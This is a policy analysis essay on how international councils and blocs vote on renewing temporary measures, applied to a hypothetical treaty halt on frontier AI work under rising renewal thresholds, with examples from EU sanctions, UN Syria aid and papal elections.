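The EU comes closest to an agreed bloc in the United Nations. Its governments hold several hundred coordination meetings a year and take a common position on most resolutions that come to a vote in the General Assembly, according to *One voice or different choice?* (Burmester and Jankowski, 2018). By the late 2000s, EU members were casting identical votes on about 70 to 80 per cent of resolutions. *Reassessing the European Union in the United Nations General Assembly* compares the EU with six other regional organisations, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Only the EU could increase its cohesion on contested votes, which are the ones that matter for a blocking minority.

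Some countries with no seat at EU meetings also align themselves with the EU's statements. In June 2025 a Polish diplomat, speaking for all the member states, explained the EU's vote on a resolution about unilateral sanctions. *Explanation of vote* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten other countries that aligned themselves with the statement, including Norway and Ukraine. Aligning with a statement doesn't commit a government to vote the same way next time, so an analyst should list these countries as likely partners and count only EU members as the bloc.

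The largest organised group is the Group of 77 (G77), which developing countries founded in 1964 and which now has 134 members. Its membership largely overlaps with that of the Non-Aligned Movement, formed to stay out of Cold War alliances. *The endurance of the G77 in international relations* (Lees 2023) cites Diana Panke's data showing that G77 states voted together more than 75 per cent of the time from 1999 to 2010. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach 2025) scores the group's General Assembly votes from 1965 to 2022 on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (complete agreement). It counts abstentions as noes, as a threshold based on all members does in effect. Cohesion was lowest in the 1960s and has been roughly level since the 1980s, even as the gap between rich and poor members widened.

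These records probably make the group look more united than it would be over a halt on AI work. Draguljić and Anspach point out that the Assembly adopts over 70 per cent of its resolutions without a vote, and that texts likely to divide the group rarely reach one. The three former G77 officials they interviewed in 2021 said the group struggles to agree on anything substantial, so the texts that reach a vote are often weak compromises. Sponsors could not hold back a renewal in the same way, because the halt would expire without a vote.

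Whether states vote with their bloc also depends on the subject. Draguljić and Anspach estimate that, with income, region and type of government held constant, the odds of Brazil, South Africa, India and China following the G77 majority were about a tenth of other members' on nuclear weapons and a sixth on arms control. They suggest that China and India were protecting their status as nuclear powers. A developing country with frontier AI developers might break with the group over a halt for a similar reason. China is free to do so in any case because it supports the group without considering itself a formal member, which is why statements come from "the Group of 77 and China".

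States that break with one group's position may still vote together. *Group Cooperation in the UN General Assembly* (Burtscher, 2025) cites Ferdinand's 2014 finding that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa tended to take a common position on security, but less so on other subjects.

Nobody appears to have published comparable cohesion figures for the IAEA Board, but Non-Aligned Movement members have split in its votes on Iran. In February 2006, Sri Lanka and Yemen voted for the resolution, while four other members, Algeria, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa, abstained. A forecast that all six would vote the same way would have been wrong about at least two of them.

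A bloc that is only fairly cohesive can still block renewal reliably if it has more members than it needs. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger 2018) adapts the Banzhaf index to teams whose members follow a leader only some of the time, but a simpler calculation is enough here. Suppose a bloc decides to refuse renewal at the 80 per cent threshold, where four refusals are enough, and each member complies with the same probability, independently of the others. A bloc of four succeeds only if all its members comply. If each does so with a probability of 0.95, the bloc prevents renewal 81 per cent of the time even if every other state votes yes. With a probability of 0.75, it succeeds only 32 per cent of the time. A bloc of six with the same 0.75 probability succeeds 83 per cent of the time, because it can still prevent renewal when two members do not comply.

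### Voting alike without an agreement

States can also vote the same way because they have seen the same evidence. Cohesion figures do not distinguish this from an agreed position, but the difference affects who can end a measure. In an agreed bloc, persuading two or three governments may be enough to move four votes. If four governments have reached the same view separately, anyone who wants to change the result has to persuade each one or produce new evidence that changes all their minds.

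Looking at what the same governments do when they have less need to coordinate can help distinguish coordinated voting from shared preferences. Hosli and Kantorowicz (2024), in *The European Union in the annual United Nations General Assembly Debates*, studied speeches from 1990 to 2019 and argue that the annual debate gives EU governments a reason to present distinct national positions. If governments vote together but speak differently, their common votes probably result partly from an agreement.

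A majority that isn't bound by an agreement can shrink as governments reassess the issue individually. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) reports that 141 states voted for pro-Ukrainian resolutions in the General Assembly just after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but only 79 did so in December 2025. The resolutions were not identical, so some of the fall may reflect differences in the texts. Even so, the initial 141 votes were a poor guide to how many governments would still vote yes almost four years later.

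For a halt on AI work, shared evidence could matter more than any bloc, because all fifteen governments might rely on the same technical assessment from the agency. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the assessment is alarming, and each government votes to renew the halt with probability 0.95 if it is alarming and 0.2 if it is reassuring. Average support is still 80 per cent, but the chance of renewal is about 80 per cent whether the threshold is eight votes or twelve. With independent votes, it was 99.6 per cent at eight and 65 per cent at twelve. When a reassuring assessment ends the halt, typically about twelve of the fifteen governments refuse to renew it, so it would also lapse under a simple majority.

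## How governments act when they know the next threshold

At the first renewal, governments already know how many votes the fourth will need, and some will plan for it. A forecast that gives each government a fixed chance of voting yes leaves out this planning. An analyst can account for it by working backwards from what each government could gain at the last threshold to how that prospect would affect the earlier votes.

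Suppose three of the fifteen governments in the running example will never vote to renew the halt, while the other twelve want it to continue. Each renewal lasts thirty days, so the fourth vote comes about 120 days after the Director-General's order. The table shows how many votes the supporters can spare at each renewal, and how many they could spare if more governments supported the halt.

| Governments in favour | First renewal (8 votes) | Second (9) | Third (11) | Fourth (12) |
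|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

If twelve governments support the halt, five would have to change their votes to defeat the first renewal, but only one would have to at the fourth. Any one of the twelve can then end the halt or demand something in return for its vote.

That price rises sharply once the supporters have no spare vote. Suppose a renewal is worth €100 million to each of twelve supporters, and one of them demands payment. At the third renewal the other eleven can refuse, because eleven votes are enough. The fourth needs all twelve votes, so the other eleven would together lose €1.1 billion if it failed, and would be better off paying anything less than that. But any of the twelve could make the same demand. If each held out for the full €1.1 billion, the demands would total €13.2 billion for a renewal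 worth €1.2 billion, and the halt could lapse even though twelve governments wanted it.

The supporters' best protection is a thirteenth vote. If they win over one opponent, perhaps by exempting a type of research it cares about, no single government can end the halt by withdrawing its support. Two could still end it together, but none of the original twelve could demand concessions by threatening to withdraw on its own. The supporters may therefore give up less by making a concession to an opponent than by meeting a supporter's demands.

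A supporter's threat also has to be believable, since the supporter would lose its own €100 million if the halt ended. The governments most likely to bargain are those that favour the halt only slightly or want something else much more.

### When doubts about the last vote affect the first

The fourth threshold can also weaken support at the first renewal. Suppose a government loses one unit of income for every thirty days the halt lasts. If the halt survives all four renewals, the agency has time to finish a safety inspection and the government gains six units; otherwise it gains nothing. Suppose also that the first three renewals will pass if this government supports them.

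By voting yes at the first renewal, the government commits itself to losing three units before the fourth vote. If the fourth renewal passes, it loses one more unit and gains six. Supporting the halt is therefore worthwhile only if the fourth renewal has more than a 60 per cent chance of passing. The required chance falls to 40 per cent at the second renewal and 20 per cent at the third, because the government has already lost some of the three units.

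In the earlier forecast with independent votes, the fourth renewal had a 65 per cent chance of passing when each government was 80 per cent likely to support it, and a 30 per cent chance when each was 70 per cent likely. This government would vote yes at the first renewal if the fourth had a 65 per cent chance of passing and no if it had a 30 per cent chance, even though the first renewal needs only eight votes.

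None of this applies if each month of the halt does more good than harm, for example because it prevents an immediate danger. A government would then vote yes every time, whatever it expected to happen later. A rising schedule is therefore more likely to end a halt early when the halt is meant to allow time for a long task.

No council of states appears to have used a renewal threshold that rises in steps, so these predictions have not been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from renewals where the threshold stayed the same and a single state could block every time. Those cases show how governments use a veto once they have it, but provide little evidence of how they behave while waiting for one.

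### Opponents wait

Opponents who cannot block the first renewal have little reason to accept a compromise if they expect a better one at the fourth. In the running example, they would put up with ninety more days of the halt and then need to win over only one of the twelve supporters.

The Catholic Church once had a rule that allowed voters to wait for a known change in the threshold, although the threshold fell instead of rising. Cardinals traditionally needed a two-thirds majority to elect a pope. In *Universi Dominici Gregis*, John Paul II (1996) kept that requirement for the early ballots but let cardinals relax it if those ballots failed. According to Agenzia Fides' *The Holy Father Pope Benedict XVI issues Motu Proprio concerning the election*, three days of unsuccessful voting led to a day of prayer, followed by three rounds of seven ballots with pauses between them. An absolute majority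 could then decide how to proceed, and could choose to lower the threshold for electing the pope to an absolute majority.

Thomas Reese, a Jesuit commentator who criticised the rule, wrote in the National Catholic Reporter that if a candidate had more than half the votes on the first day, his supporters could hold firm for ten to twelve days, then change the rule and elect him. Since everyone knew this, Reese expected the minority to give in much sooner.

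The 2005 election is weak evidence that he was right. CBS News reported that Joseph Ratzinger won on the fourth ballot with 84 of 115 votes, above the 77 he needed under the two-thirds rule. According to Reese, cardinals who took part told a reporter they knew anyone close to a majority would be hard to stop. This suggests that the lower threshold affected the early ballots without ever coming into force, although a popular candidate might have won just as quickly under the old rule.

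Ratzinger, as Pope Benedict XVI, abolished the change in June 2007. In his later letter *Normas Nonnullas*, he described this as reinstating the traditional norm that a valid election always needs the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals present. For long deadlocks, he replaced the earlier rule with a run-off between the two leading candidates, still with a two-thirds threshold. Reese objected that the cardinals could then get stuck, unable to choose a third candidate as a compromise.

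A rising threshold gives the minority a reason to wait, as a falling one does for the majority. But the incentive is weaker in the running example, because the three opponents of the halt still need a fourth government, whereas a majority of cardinals that held together was certain to win eventually. The opponents also bear the cost of the halt while they wait. A frontier-AI state losing a great deal of money each month might accept a narrower halt at the first renewal, but a state with no developers could wait at almost no cost.

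### Supporters sell their votes

The European Union's sanctions on Russia show how governments bargain when every one of them can block a renewal. One set of measures restricts trade, finance and energy. Another freezes the assets of listed people and organisations and bans those people from travelling to the EU. Both expire unless the member states renew them unanimously. An abstention does not prevent unanimity, so a government that wants to block a renewal has to vote against it.

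Newsbomb's *Σλοβακία* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the EU settled on a six-month renewal period for the list to meet the objections of Hungary under Viktor Orbán. Accepting the shorter period secured one renewal, but it also gave Orbán's government more expiry dates at which to bargain, and it used them to press for more. Orbán had also blocked one-year renewals of the economic sanctions, according to cash.ch's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate*.

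Threats did not always succeed. In March 2026, Slovakia and Hungary wanted the EU to remove two billionaires, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, from the sanctions list. Fakti.bg's *EU extends sanctions against Russia for another six months* reports that both men stayed on it. The compromise cut the proposed extension from twelve months to six, which allowed the two governments to raise the matter again in September. The EU also removed two other people, citing weak evidence against them, so this may not have been a concession.

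By September Orbán had lost office, and Slovakia was at first the only government to refuse a twelve-month renewal. France then joined it in seeking Usmanov's removal from the list. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reported that ambassadors extended the list by seven days on 14 September, when it was about to expire. Yeni Şafak's *EU extends Russia sanctions talks over Usmanov delisting dispute* described this as the first such delay since the full-scale war began in 2022 and said the other 25 governments opposed removing him. France and Slovakia must have accepted the extra week, since either could have blocked it. They evidently wanted a concession in return for renewal more than they wanted the sanctions to end.

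The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* (2026) reports that on 22 September the EU removed the billionaires Usmanov and Fridman from its Russia sanctions list, along with a former university rector and a company linked to an oil tanker fleet, and renewed the rest of the list for three years. Luxembourg had supported Fridman's removal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026), the other governments got the longer renewal in return for delisting the two billionaires.

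| EU renewal in 2026 | Period agreed | Result of the bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| List of individuals, March | 6 months | Usmanov and Fridman stayed on; proposed period cut from 12 months |
| Economic sanctions, June | 12 months | First one-year renewal, after Orbán left office |
| List of individuals, 14 September | 7 days | More time to negotiate |
| List of individuals, 22 September | 36 months | Usmanov and Fridman removed |

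The concession France sought had little to do with Russia. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) connects the French request to a prisoner release involving Azerbaijan. An analyst who looked only at France's views on the war would have counted France as a safe vote for renewal. Similarly, a government with no objection to a halt on AI work might withhold its vote over a trade dispute or a detained citizen.

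Latvia had the same formal veto as France but much less leverage, because it wanted the opposite outcome and a no vote would have let the whole list expire. Babel's *EU to extend personal sanctions against Russia for three years* (2026) reports that Latvia resisted the removals until the end, then abstained and prepared its own national sanctions against the two men. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, called it a choice "between a bad and a much worse" decision. When a measure expires unless it is renewed, a government that badly wants it to continue cannot easily threaten to veto the renewal.

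Most renewals of the list have been less dramatic. The EU extended it on time for six months in both March and September 2025. Each of the 27 governments has a veto, yet together they have kept this temporary measure in force for years and expanded it. The list grew from nearly 2,400 names in March 2025, according to EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2025), to around 2,600 in March 2026, according to the EEAS notice of that renewal. Such notices record only the outcome, so some of these renewals may have involved concessions too.

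### A price paid out of the measure itself

At the UN Security Council, Russia repeatedly obtained cuts to a measure in exchange for letting the Council renew it. In July 2014 the Council allowed UN agencies to bring aid into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. The authorisation would expire unless the Council renewed it, which required nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia, a permanent member and an ally of the Syrian government, could have ended the authorisation by vetoing the first renewal.

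| Date | Crossings | Period authorised |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
| December 2014 to December 2018 (five renewals) | 4 | About a year each |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2021 | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more after a report by the Secretary-General |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | None | Russia vetoed renewal |

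The first five renewals kept all four crossings open. Russia voted for the first three and abstained on the next two. In December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have kept three crossings, and three weeks later the Council settled for two. Russia and China vetoed two more drafts in July 2020 before the Council accepted a single crossing, at Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal, and the Council adopted a six-month one four days later.

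Each time, the supporters preferred a smaller operation to none, so Russia could obtain a reduction, let the rest continue and seek further reductions when it expired. The shorter periods meant that the next negotiation came sooner.

This stopped working on 11 July 2023, when Russia vetoed a draft by Brazil and Switzerland that would have renewed the authorisation for nine months. Russia's own proposal, for six months with conditions closer to its position, won only two votes, and the authorisation lapsed. The supporters may have been more willing to refuse Russia's terms because Syria had begun allowing UN convoys through two other crossings after the February 2023 earthquake, which gave them some prospect of continuing deliveries without the Council.

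A halt on AI work could shrink in the same way. If the fourth renewal required twelve votes and only twelve governments supported the halt, any one of them could demand an exemption for its largest company. If the others agreed, thirty days later it could demand another exemption, and so could the other eleven. A record of whether each renewal passed would not show how much these exemptions had narrowed the halt.

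### The majority acts while it needs fewer votes

Supporters who expect to lose the fourth renewal can try to do as much as possible beforehand. With eight votes at the first renewal, they could widen the halt to more types of research, or order developers to dismantle computing clusters, which a later lapse would not reverse. They might also ask for one long renewal instead of several short ones, if the treaty lets the Council choose the period.

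A longer period can also make a compromise more reliable. An opponent might offer to support the halt at every renewal in return for a narrower scope, but it could break that promise at the fourth vote. If the Council adopts the narrower halt for the whole period at once, the compromise doesn't depend on how the opponent votes later in that period.

The EU's three-year renewal took one unanimous decision, whereas six-month renewals would have required six over the same period. This gave governments five fewer chances to ask for more names to come off the list. However, supporters of the longer period had to make concessions to governments with a veto. Under a rising schedule, eight governments could vote for a long first renewal without the consent of the other seven, which would defeat much of the purpose of the later thresholds.

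The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea are a more extreme case of putting the important decisions first. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored violations from 2009 needed annual renewal. The Council renewed it every year from 2010 to 2023. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the next renewal after failing to get the sanctions themselves reviewed regularly. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

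Russia could end the panel alone because the panel needed the Council's approval to continue, but lifting the sanctions would need a new resolution, which the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto. David Caron, an American professor of international law, named this problem the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). When a measure has no end date, one permanent member can keep it in force even if every other member wants to end it. Caron was concerned with the sanctions the Council imposed in August 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Most of those sanctions lasted until May 2003.

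The EU's long renewal has a similar effect. Until September 2026, France or Slovakia could wait at most six months for the list to come up for renewal, then refuse to renew it. Now the remaining names stay on the list until September 2029 unless the governments unanimously remove them, so Latvia alone can block a removal. Names can also come off the list through the courts. In 2024 the EU's court annulled earlier decisions to list Fridman, according to Fakti.bg, although newer decisions kept him under sanctions.

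In the running example, a pause order with no expiry date would let a minority block the end of the pause instead of its renewal. If lifting the order took twelve votes, any four governments could keep it in force. The same four could end a pause with an expiry date by refusing to vote yes at the fourth renewal.

### The majority moves the measure

If supporters cannot secure a renewal, they may look for a legal basis that doesn't require one. The EU did this in December 2025 with the assets of Russia's central bank, which it had frozen in 2022. The freeze had depended on unanimous renewal every six months. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), governments considering using the assets to support a loan to Ukraine worried that a veto would force the EU to return the money to Russia.

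On 12 December the Council used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause for economic measures, to immobilise the assets without a fixed end date. This article allows a decision by qualified majority, according to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS 2025). A single government could therefore neither block the move nor undo it six months later by refusing a renewal. The other sanctions still needed unanimous renewal, but vetoing them could no longer free the central bank's assets.

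Moving the measure to Article 122 drew legal and democratic objections. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the lasting freeze is still mainly foreign policy, for which Article 122 gives the EU no authority. It warns that this legal weakness could undermine the assets' use as security for a €90 billion loan. A measure that avoids a veto may therefore become easier to challenge in court. SIEPS also criticised the lack of democratic control and transparency under Article 122.

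SIEPS warned that governments strongly opposed to the move might retaliate for losing such a vote by blocking later decisions that need unanimity. Hungary was blocking a new package of sanctions in March 2026, which is consistent with the warning but does not confirm it, because Hungary's stated reason was an interruption to its supply of Russian oil. The EU had adopted the package by June, when EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) counted twenty packages since the invasion and reported that leaders wanted another.

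The two Security Council measures also continued in other forms, with less authority. Syria agreed in July 2023 that the UN could keep using Bab al-Hawa, and convoys resumed in September. The aid now depended on the permission of the government that the original resolution had bypassed. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced their own monitoring team for North Korea in October 2024. Russia cannot veto its work, but the team has no mandate from the Security Council, and other states have no duty to help it.

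If a vote to renew the AI halt failed to reach the 80 per cent threshold, the agency could issue the pause orders described earlier, which need no renewal vote. If it lacked that power, the governments that had voted yes could impose national bans, but these would do little if the frontier-AI states had withheld their votes. Latvia's national sanctions are similarly limited because they cannot freeze Usmanov's assets in France.

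## Whether a few states should be able to end an emergency measure

Ackerman's reasons for letting small minorities end an emergency all concern national legislatures, and some apply better than others to a council of states.

### Ackerman's reasons

Ackerman argues that people get used to emergency powers. A vote every two months makes politicians and the press ask again whether the emergency is necessary, but if a bare majority approves it every time, the vote becomes routine and the public stops regarding the powers as exceptional. Meanwhile, he argues, the harm from detention without the usual evidence grows rather than all occurring at the outset, because six months in custody disrupts a life far more than a week does.

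A rising threshold is meant to break this habit. He thought that in a divided society only continuing attacks could keep 80 per cent of legislators in agreement, so lasting support at that level would be a sign that the danger was plain.

He also expected ruling parties to exploit emergencies at elections by telling voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. A party that needs opposition votes to continue the emergency can't easily claim to be saving the country by itself. A president who will soon need 70 or 80 per cent support for renewal also has a reason to show restraint from the start, for example by avoiding arbitrary arrests, so the emergency should be milder as well as shorter.

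This requires some legislators who are willing to vote against renewal. Ackerman thought they could vote yes at first, when their votes made no difference, and point to that record when they later changed sides. As evidence that such legislators existed, he cited an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard. In the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act by overwhelming margins after the 2001 attacks, 115 members of the House of Representatives sided with the organisation on at least 80 per cent of fifteen issues. Blocking a renewal that needs 80 per cent approval would take 88 of the House's 435 members.

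### Replies and answers

The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that the votes would work this way. They drew on Cass Sunstein's research into group decisions, which suggests that people often keep quiet when most others disagree with them, and that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Repeated votes and supermajority rules may strengthen these tendencies. Each renewal could then draw waverers into the majority instead of giving them a chance to leave it, although Tribe and Gudridge accepted that nobody could know this in advance.

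Ackerman (2004) objected in *This Is Not a War*, a reply published alongside their essay, that Sunstein's evidence came from juries. Jurors are new to making decisions and deliberate in isolation, whereas legislators hear competing arguments every day. He added that if supermajority rules inflamed opinion, the two-thirds rule for overriding a president's veto should make overrides more likely, and nobody proposes abolishing it for that reason. This is a good answer, but neither side had evidence from a legislature voting under rising thresholds.

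Tribe and Gudridge also predicted that after a few false alarms the public would see each new declaration as a "fairly empty political exercise". Ackerman thought legislators would take the votes seriously because they would have to face constituents angry about curfews and detentions. He also relied on the automatic lapse, which the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lacks. That Act requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but Congress had not done so and the emergencies had continued anyway.

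Tribe and Gudridge's objection about timing is harder to answer. They expected the terrorist threat to be more or less constant, so they favored narrow powers that were always available. They objected that Ackerman's emergency was broad and "short when it needs to be long", and that attackers could learn from its published timetable how long to wait. Ackerman replied that the danger is greatest soon after a first attack, because a competent group will prepare several strikes before carrying out any. He expected most emergencies to end within six or eight months, so his answer works only for a danger that fades in that time.

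In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, a response to a later book by Ackerman, Vermeule (2006) argued that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. In Vermeule's view, a proposal defeats itself when it attributes to politicians motives, beliefs or opportunities that are incompatible with its solution. A critic could ask why politicians who exploit panic would enact a rule that stops them from doing so. Ackerman had already conceded some of this in 2004, when he admitted that the president and Congress might turn his statute into a sweeping authorisation of abuses, and hoped they would legislate during a calm period.

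Writing the rules in a calm period would help less with a treaty than with a domestic emergency law. Legislators who write an emergency law in quiet times don't know which party will be in power when the next crisis comes, so they have some reason to be fair to both. A government whose companies lead in AI already knows that a halt would restrict them, and it would negotiate the voting rule with that in mind.

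### From legislators to governments

Governments can also get used to a measure, and a high renewal threshold doesn't reliably prevent this. The EU kept renewing its sanctions list for years even though any one of 27 governments could have ended it.

In a council, 80 per cent support is weaker evidence of a plain danger, and a failure to reach 80 per cent is also weaker evidence that the danger has passed. Twelve governments may vote yes because the danger is obvious, or because the sponsors have given some of them what they wanted. Four may refuse because the danger has passed, or because of a dispute about something else.

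Abuse would also look different in a council, where the majority could use a halt to hold back economic rivals rather than to win an election. In a legislature, both sides have a reason to restrain themselves because the opposition may later govern. That reason is weaker in a council, because states without frontier developers are unlikely to change places with the frontier-AI states while a halt lasts.

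The prospect of later votes would probably make a halt milder, since a Director-General who expects to need twelve votes will consider what the twelfth government would accept when drafting the first order. Milder detention measures mean that fewer innocent people lose their liberty, but a milder halt on dangerous research may exempt the laboratory whose government is hardest to persuade.

The political pressure that Ackerman relied on would also be uneven. Developers and investors in the frontier-AI states would complain about every month of the halt, while few people in most other member states would notice it. The objection about timing is stronger here than it was for terrorism, because a danger from AI need not fade in six or eight months. A training method that produces systems nobody can control stays dangerous until someone finds a remedy. A developer could keep its staff and machines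 ready for the fourth renewal, much as an attacker could wait for an emergency to expire.

### Frontier-AI states as judges of their own case

If four frontier-AI states can end the halt under an 80 per cent renewal threshold, they are deciding whether to restrict their own industry. They would gain much of the income and military advantage from resuming the work, while the whole world would share the risk. The Security Council gives some idea of what can happen when a few states can block a decision. Gould and Rablen (2018) note in *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?* that in many recent conflicts, a permanent member's threat to use its veto has left the Council unable to act.

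There are two main arguments for letting the frontier-AI states block renewal anyway. One is that a halt they reject may be unenforceable, because the agency would depend on governments to keep data centres within their borders from running prohibited work. If the rest of the Council outvoted them, the frontier-AI states might ignore the halt or leave the treaty, and the agency would then lose its monitoring as well. Giving them a lawful way to end the halt might keep them in the treaty.

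The other argument is that the eleven remaining governments could prolong the halt while bearing almost none of the burden. Ackerman saw value in giving a vote to those who bear the burden. He expected his escalator to protect Arab and Muslim minorities better in Europe than in the United States because those minorities were larger in Europe. He also wanted the state to compensate innocent detainees, and in his reply he compared them to landowners whose property the state takes for a road. If the eleven governments had to help pay for the halt, they would have more reason to ask whether it was still necessary.

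The argument from enforcement does not support a rule that lets any four states block renewal. A single frontier-AI state could make the halt ineffective by defying it, but cannot block renewal alone in this Council. Yet four states without any AI developers can block it, although the halt hardly depends on their cooperation. The argument therefore supports a special role for particular states rather than a high threshold for everyone. It also assumes that governments will defy a decision they voted against, when some would comply to avoid losing allies or trade.

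Frontier-AI states may also have interests on both sides, since their own populations would be exposed to the danger. They probably know the most about the technory as well. Their veto might block a mistaken renewal as well as a justified one, so the choice of threshold depends on how often each kind of mistake, renewing wrongly or blocking wrongly, would happen and how much harm it would do.

### Ending too early and continuing too long

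Suppose each of the fifteen governments has a 0.7 probability of correctly judging whether the danger persists, independently of the others, and votes to renew the halt if it thinks the danger persists. The Council can then err by ending the halt while the danger persists or by renewing it after the danger has passed. The last column of the table shows how harmful a needless renewal must be, as a multiple of the harm from ending the halt too early, for each threshold to be the best choice. It assumes that the danger is as likely to persist as not.

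| Yes votes needed | Chance of ending the halt while the danger persists | Chance of renewing it after the danger has passed | Relative cost of a needless renewal at which this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 9 (60 per cent) | 0.13 | 0.015 | 2.3 to 13 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.004 | 13 to 69 |
| 11 (70 per cent) | 0.48 | 0.0007 | 69 to 377 |
| 12 (80 per cent) | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 377 to 2,050 |

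At an 80 per cent threshold, the Council would wrongly end the halt in seven cases out of ten. The risk of a needless renewal would fall from one in twenty to about one in 11,000, but most of that reduction comes from the first one or two extra votes required.

The figures in the last column come from comparing how likely a given vote is in each situation. If *n* governments each judge correctly with probability *c*, a vote with *k* in favour is more likely when the danger persists by a factor of

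(*c* / (1 − *c*))^(2*k* − *n*)

If each state independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the halt is still needed, and the odds are even before the vote, an 11–4 vote to renew raises the odds that it is needed to (0.7 / 0.3)^7, or about 377 to 1. A threshold of twelve votes would end the halt anyway, which makes sense only if a needless renewal does more than 377 times as much harm as a premature end.

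For a danger that could kill many people, ending the halt too early is probably more harmful than renewing it needlessly. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the best threshold is five yes votes out of fifteen, well below a majority. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely will want a higher threshold, but not by as much as one might expect. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the danger persists, the odds against it are four to one, and the figures in the last column fall to a quarter of their values. Twelve votes would then be best only if a needless renewal were more than 94 times as harmful as a premature end.

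A high threshold is less risky when governments judge more accurately. If each government is right with probability 0.9, the halt would wrongly end in only 6 per cent of cases under a threshold of twelve. This figure assumes that governments make mistakes independently, which would no longer hold if they shared one technical assessment.

### How quickly the danger fades

A danger that fades quickly seems to justify a rising threshold. Suppose the danger is certain when the Director-General issues the order and has a 50 per cent chance of ending in each thirty-day period after that. By the fourth renewal, the chance that it persists is one in sixteen. If wrongly renewing the order is as harmful as wrongly ending it, the best thresholds for the four renewals are eight, nine, nine and ten votes. If the danger has only a 10 per cent chance of ending in each period, no renewal should need more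 than eight votes.

However, this calculation leaves out the evidence from earlier votes. The halt reaches its fourth renewal only if the Council has renewed it three times, and the third renewal is good evidence that the danger was still present a month earlier. With a majority threshold throughout, the chance that the danger persists at the fourth renewal is about 47 per cent when those votes are taken into account, instead of 6. The best threshold is then eight votes at every renewal. A fading danger is therefore a weak reason to raise the threshold, provided governments judge the evidence afresh each time.

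Ackerman feared that legislators would not do this, and his concern about habit is a better argument for a rising threshold. Suppose governments have got used to renewing the halt, so that each votes to renew with probability 0.9 if the danger persists and 0.6 if it has passed. The next table compares this with two cases in which some governments follow their interests and the rest are right with probability 0.7. In each cell, the first number is the chance of ending the halt too early and the second is the chance of renewing it needlessly.

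| How governments vote | 8 votes | 9 votes | 11 votes | 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lean towards yes out of habit | under 0.001 / 0.79 | under 0.001 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
| Four frontier-AI states always refuse | 0.43 / 0.004 | 0.69 / under 0.001 | 0.98 / under 0.001 | 1 / 0 |
| Eleven other states always vote yes | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.008 / 0.76 |

If all governments vote partly out of habit, and both mistakes are equally likely and equally harmful, the best threshold is twelve votes. A majority threshold would keep the halt in force in four out of five cases where the danger had passed.

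If the frontier-AI states always vote against renewal, each increase in the threshold makes the Council more likely to end a halt while the danger remains, which is its worst mistake. At twelve votes the halt always ends, because there are only eleven other governments. Even under a majority threshold, the Council makes this mistake in 43 per cent of cases, because renewal needs eight of those eleven governments to recognise the danger.

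If the other eleven always vote yes, they can meet the first three thresholds on their own. At twelve votes they need one frontier-AI state, and there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the four will mistakenly think the danger persists. The frontier-AI states can protect themselves from a majority that bears none of the burden only if they coordinate their no votes.

If both groups follow their interests, every vote is eleven to four. The halt is renewed three times and ends at the fourth vote, 120 days after the order, whether or not the danger has passed.

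### How much blocking power leaders choose

Governments negotiating a treaty may want more blocking power than these calculations justify. Gould and Rablen looked for this preference in the EU's current voting rule, which heads of government agreed in 2007 as part of the Treaty of Lisbon. They tested for *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Loss-averse leaders would worry more about decisions that hurt their countries than about missing decisions that help, so they would choose a voting rule that makes proposals too hard to pass.

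Their model treats the rule as a bargain over three numbers: the share of states needed, the share of population needed, and the minimum number of states that can block. Each future proposal brings a country either a gain or an equal loss, and if the leaders fail to agree on a rule, every decision requires unanimity. Gould and Rablen varied the weight that leaders give to losses until the model's bargain had the same ratio of blocking power to initiating power as the actual rule. The two ratios matched when losses counted 4.4 times as much as gains. Earlier research on other people gave figures between 1.07 and 4.8, centred on about two.

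The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, a leader who dislikes losses looks the same as one who expects the damage from a harmful decision to be 4.4 times the benefit from a good one. Unanimity is also a doubtful fallback, because the EU already had a majority rule and could presumably have kept it. Each country's bargaining strength is estimated from how well it did under the rule the model is supposed to explain.

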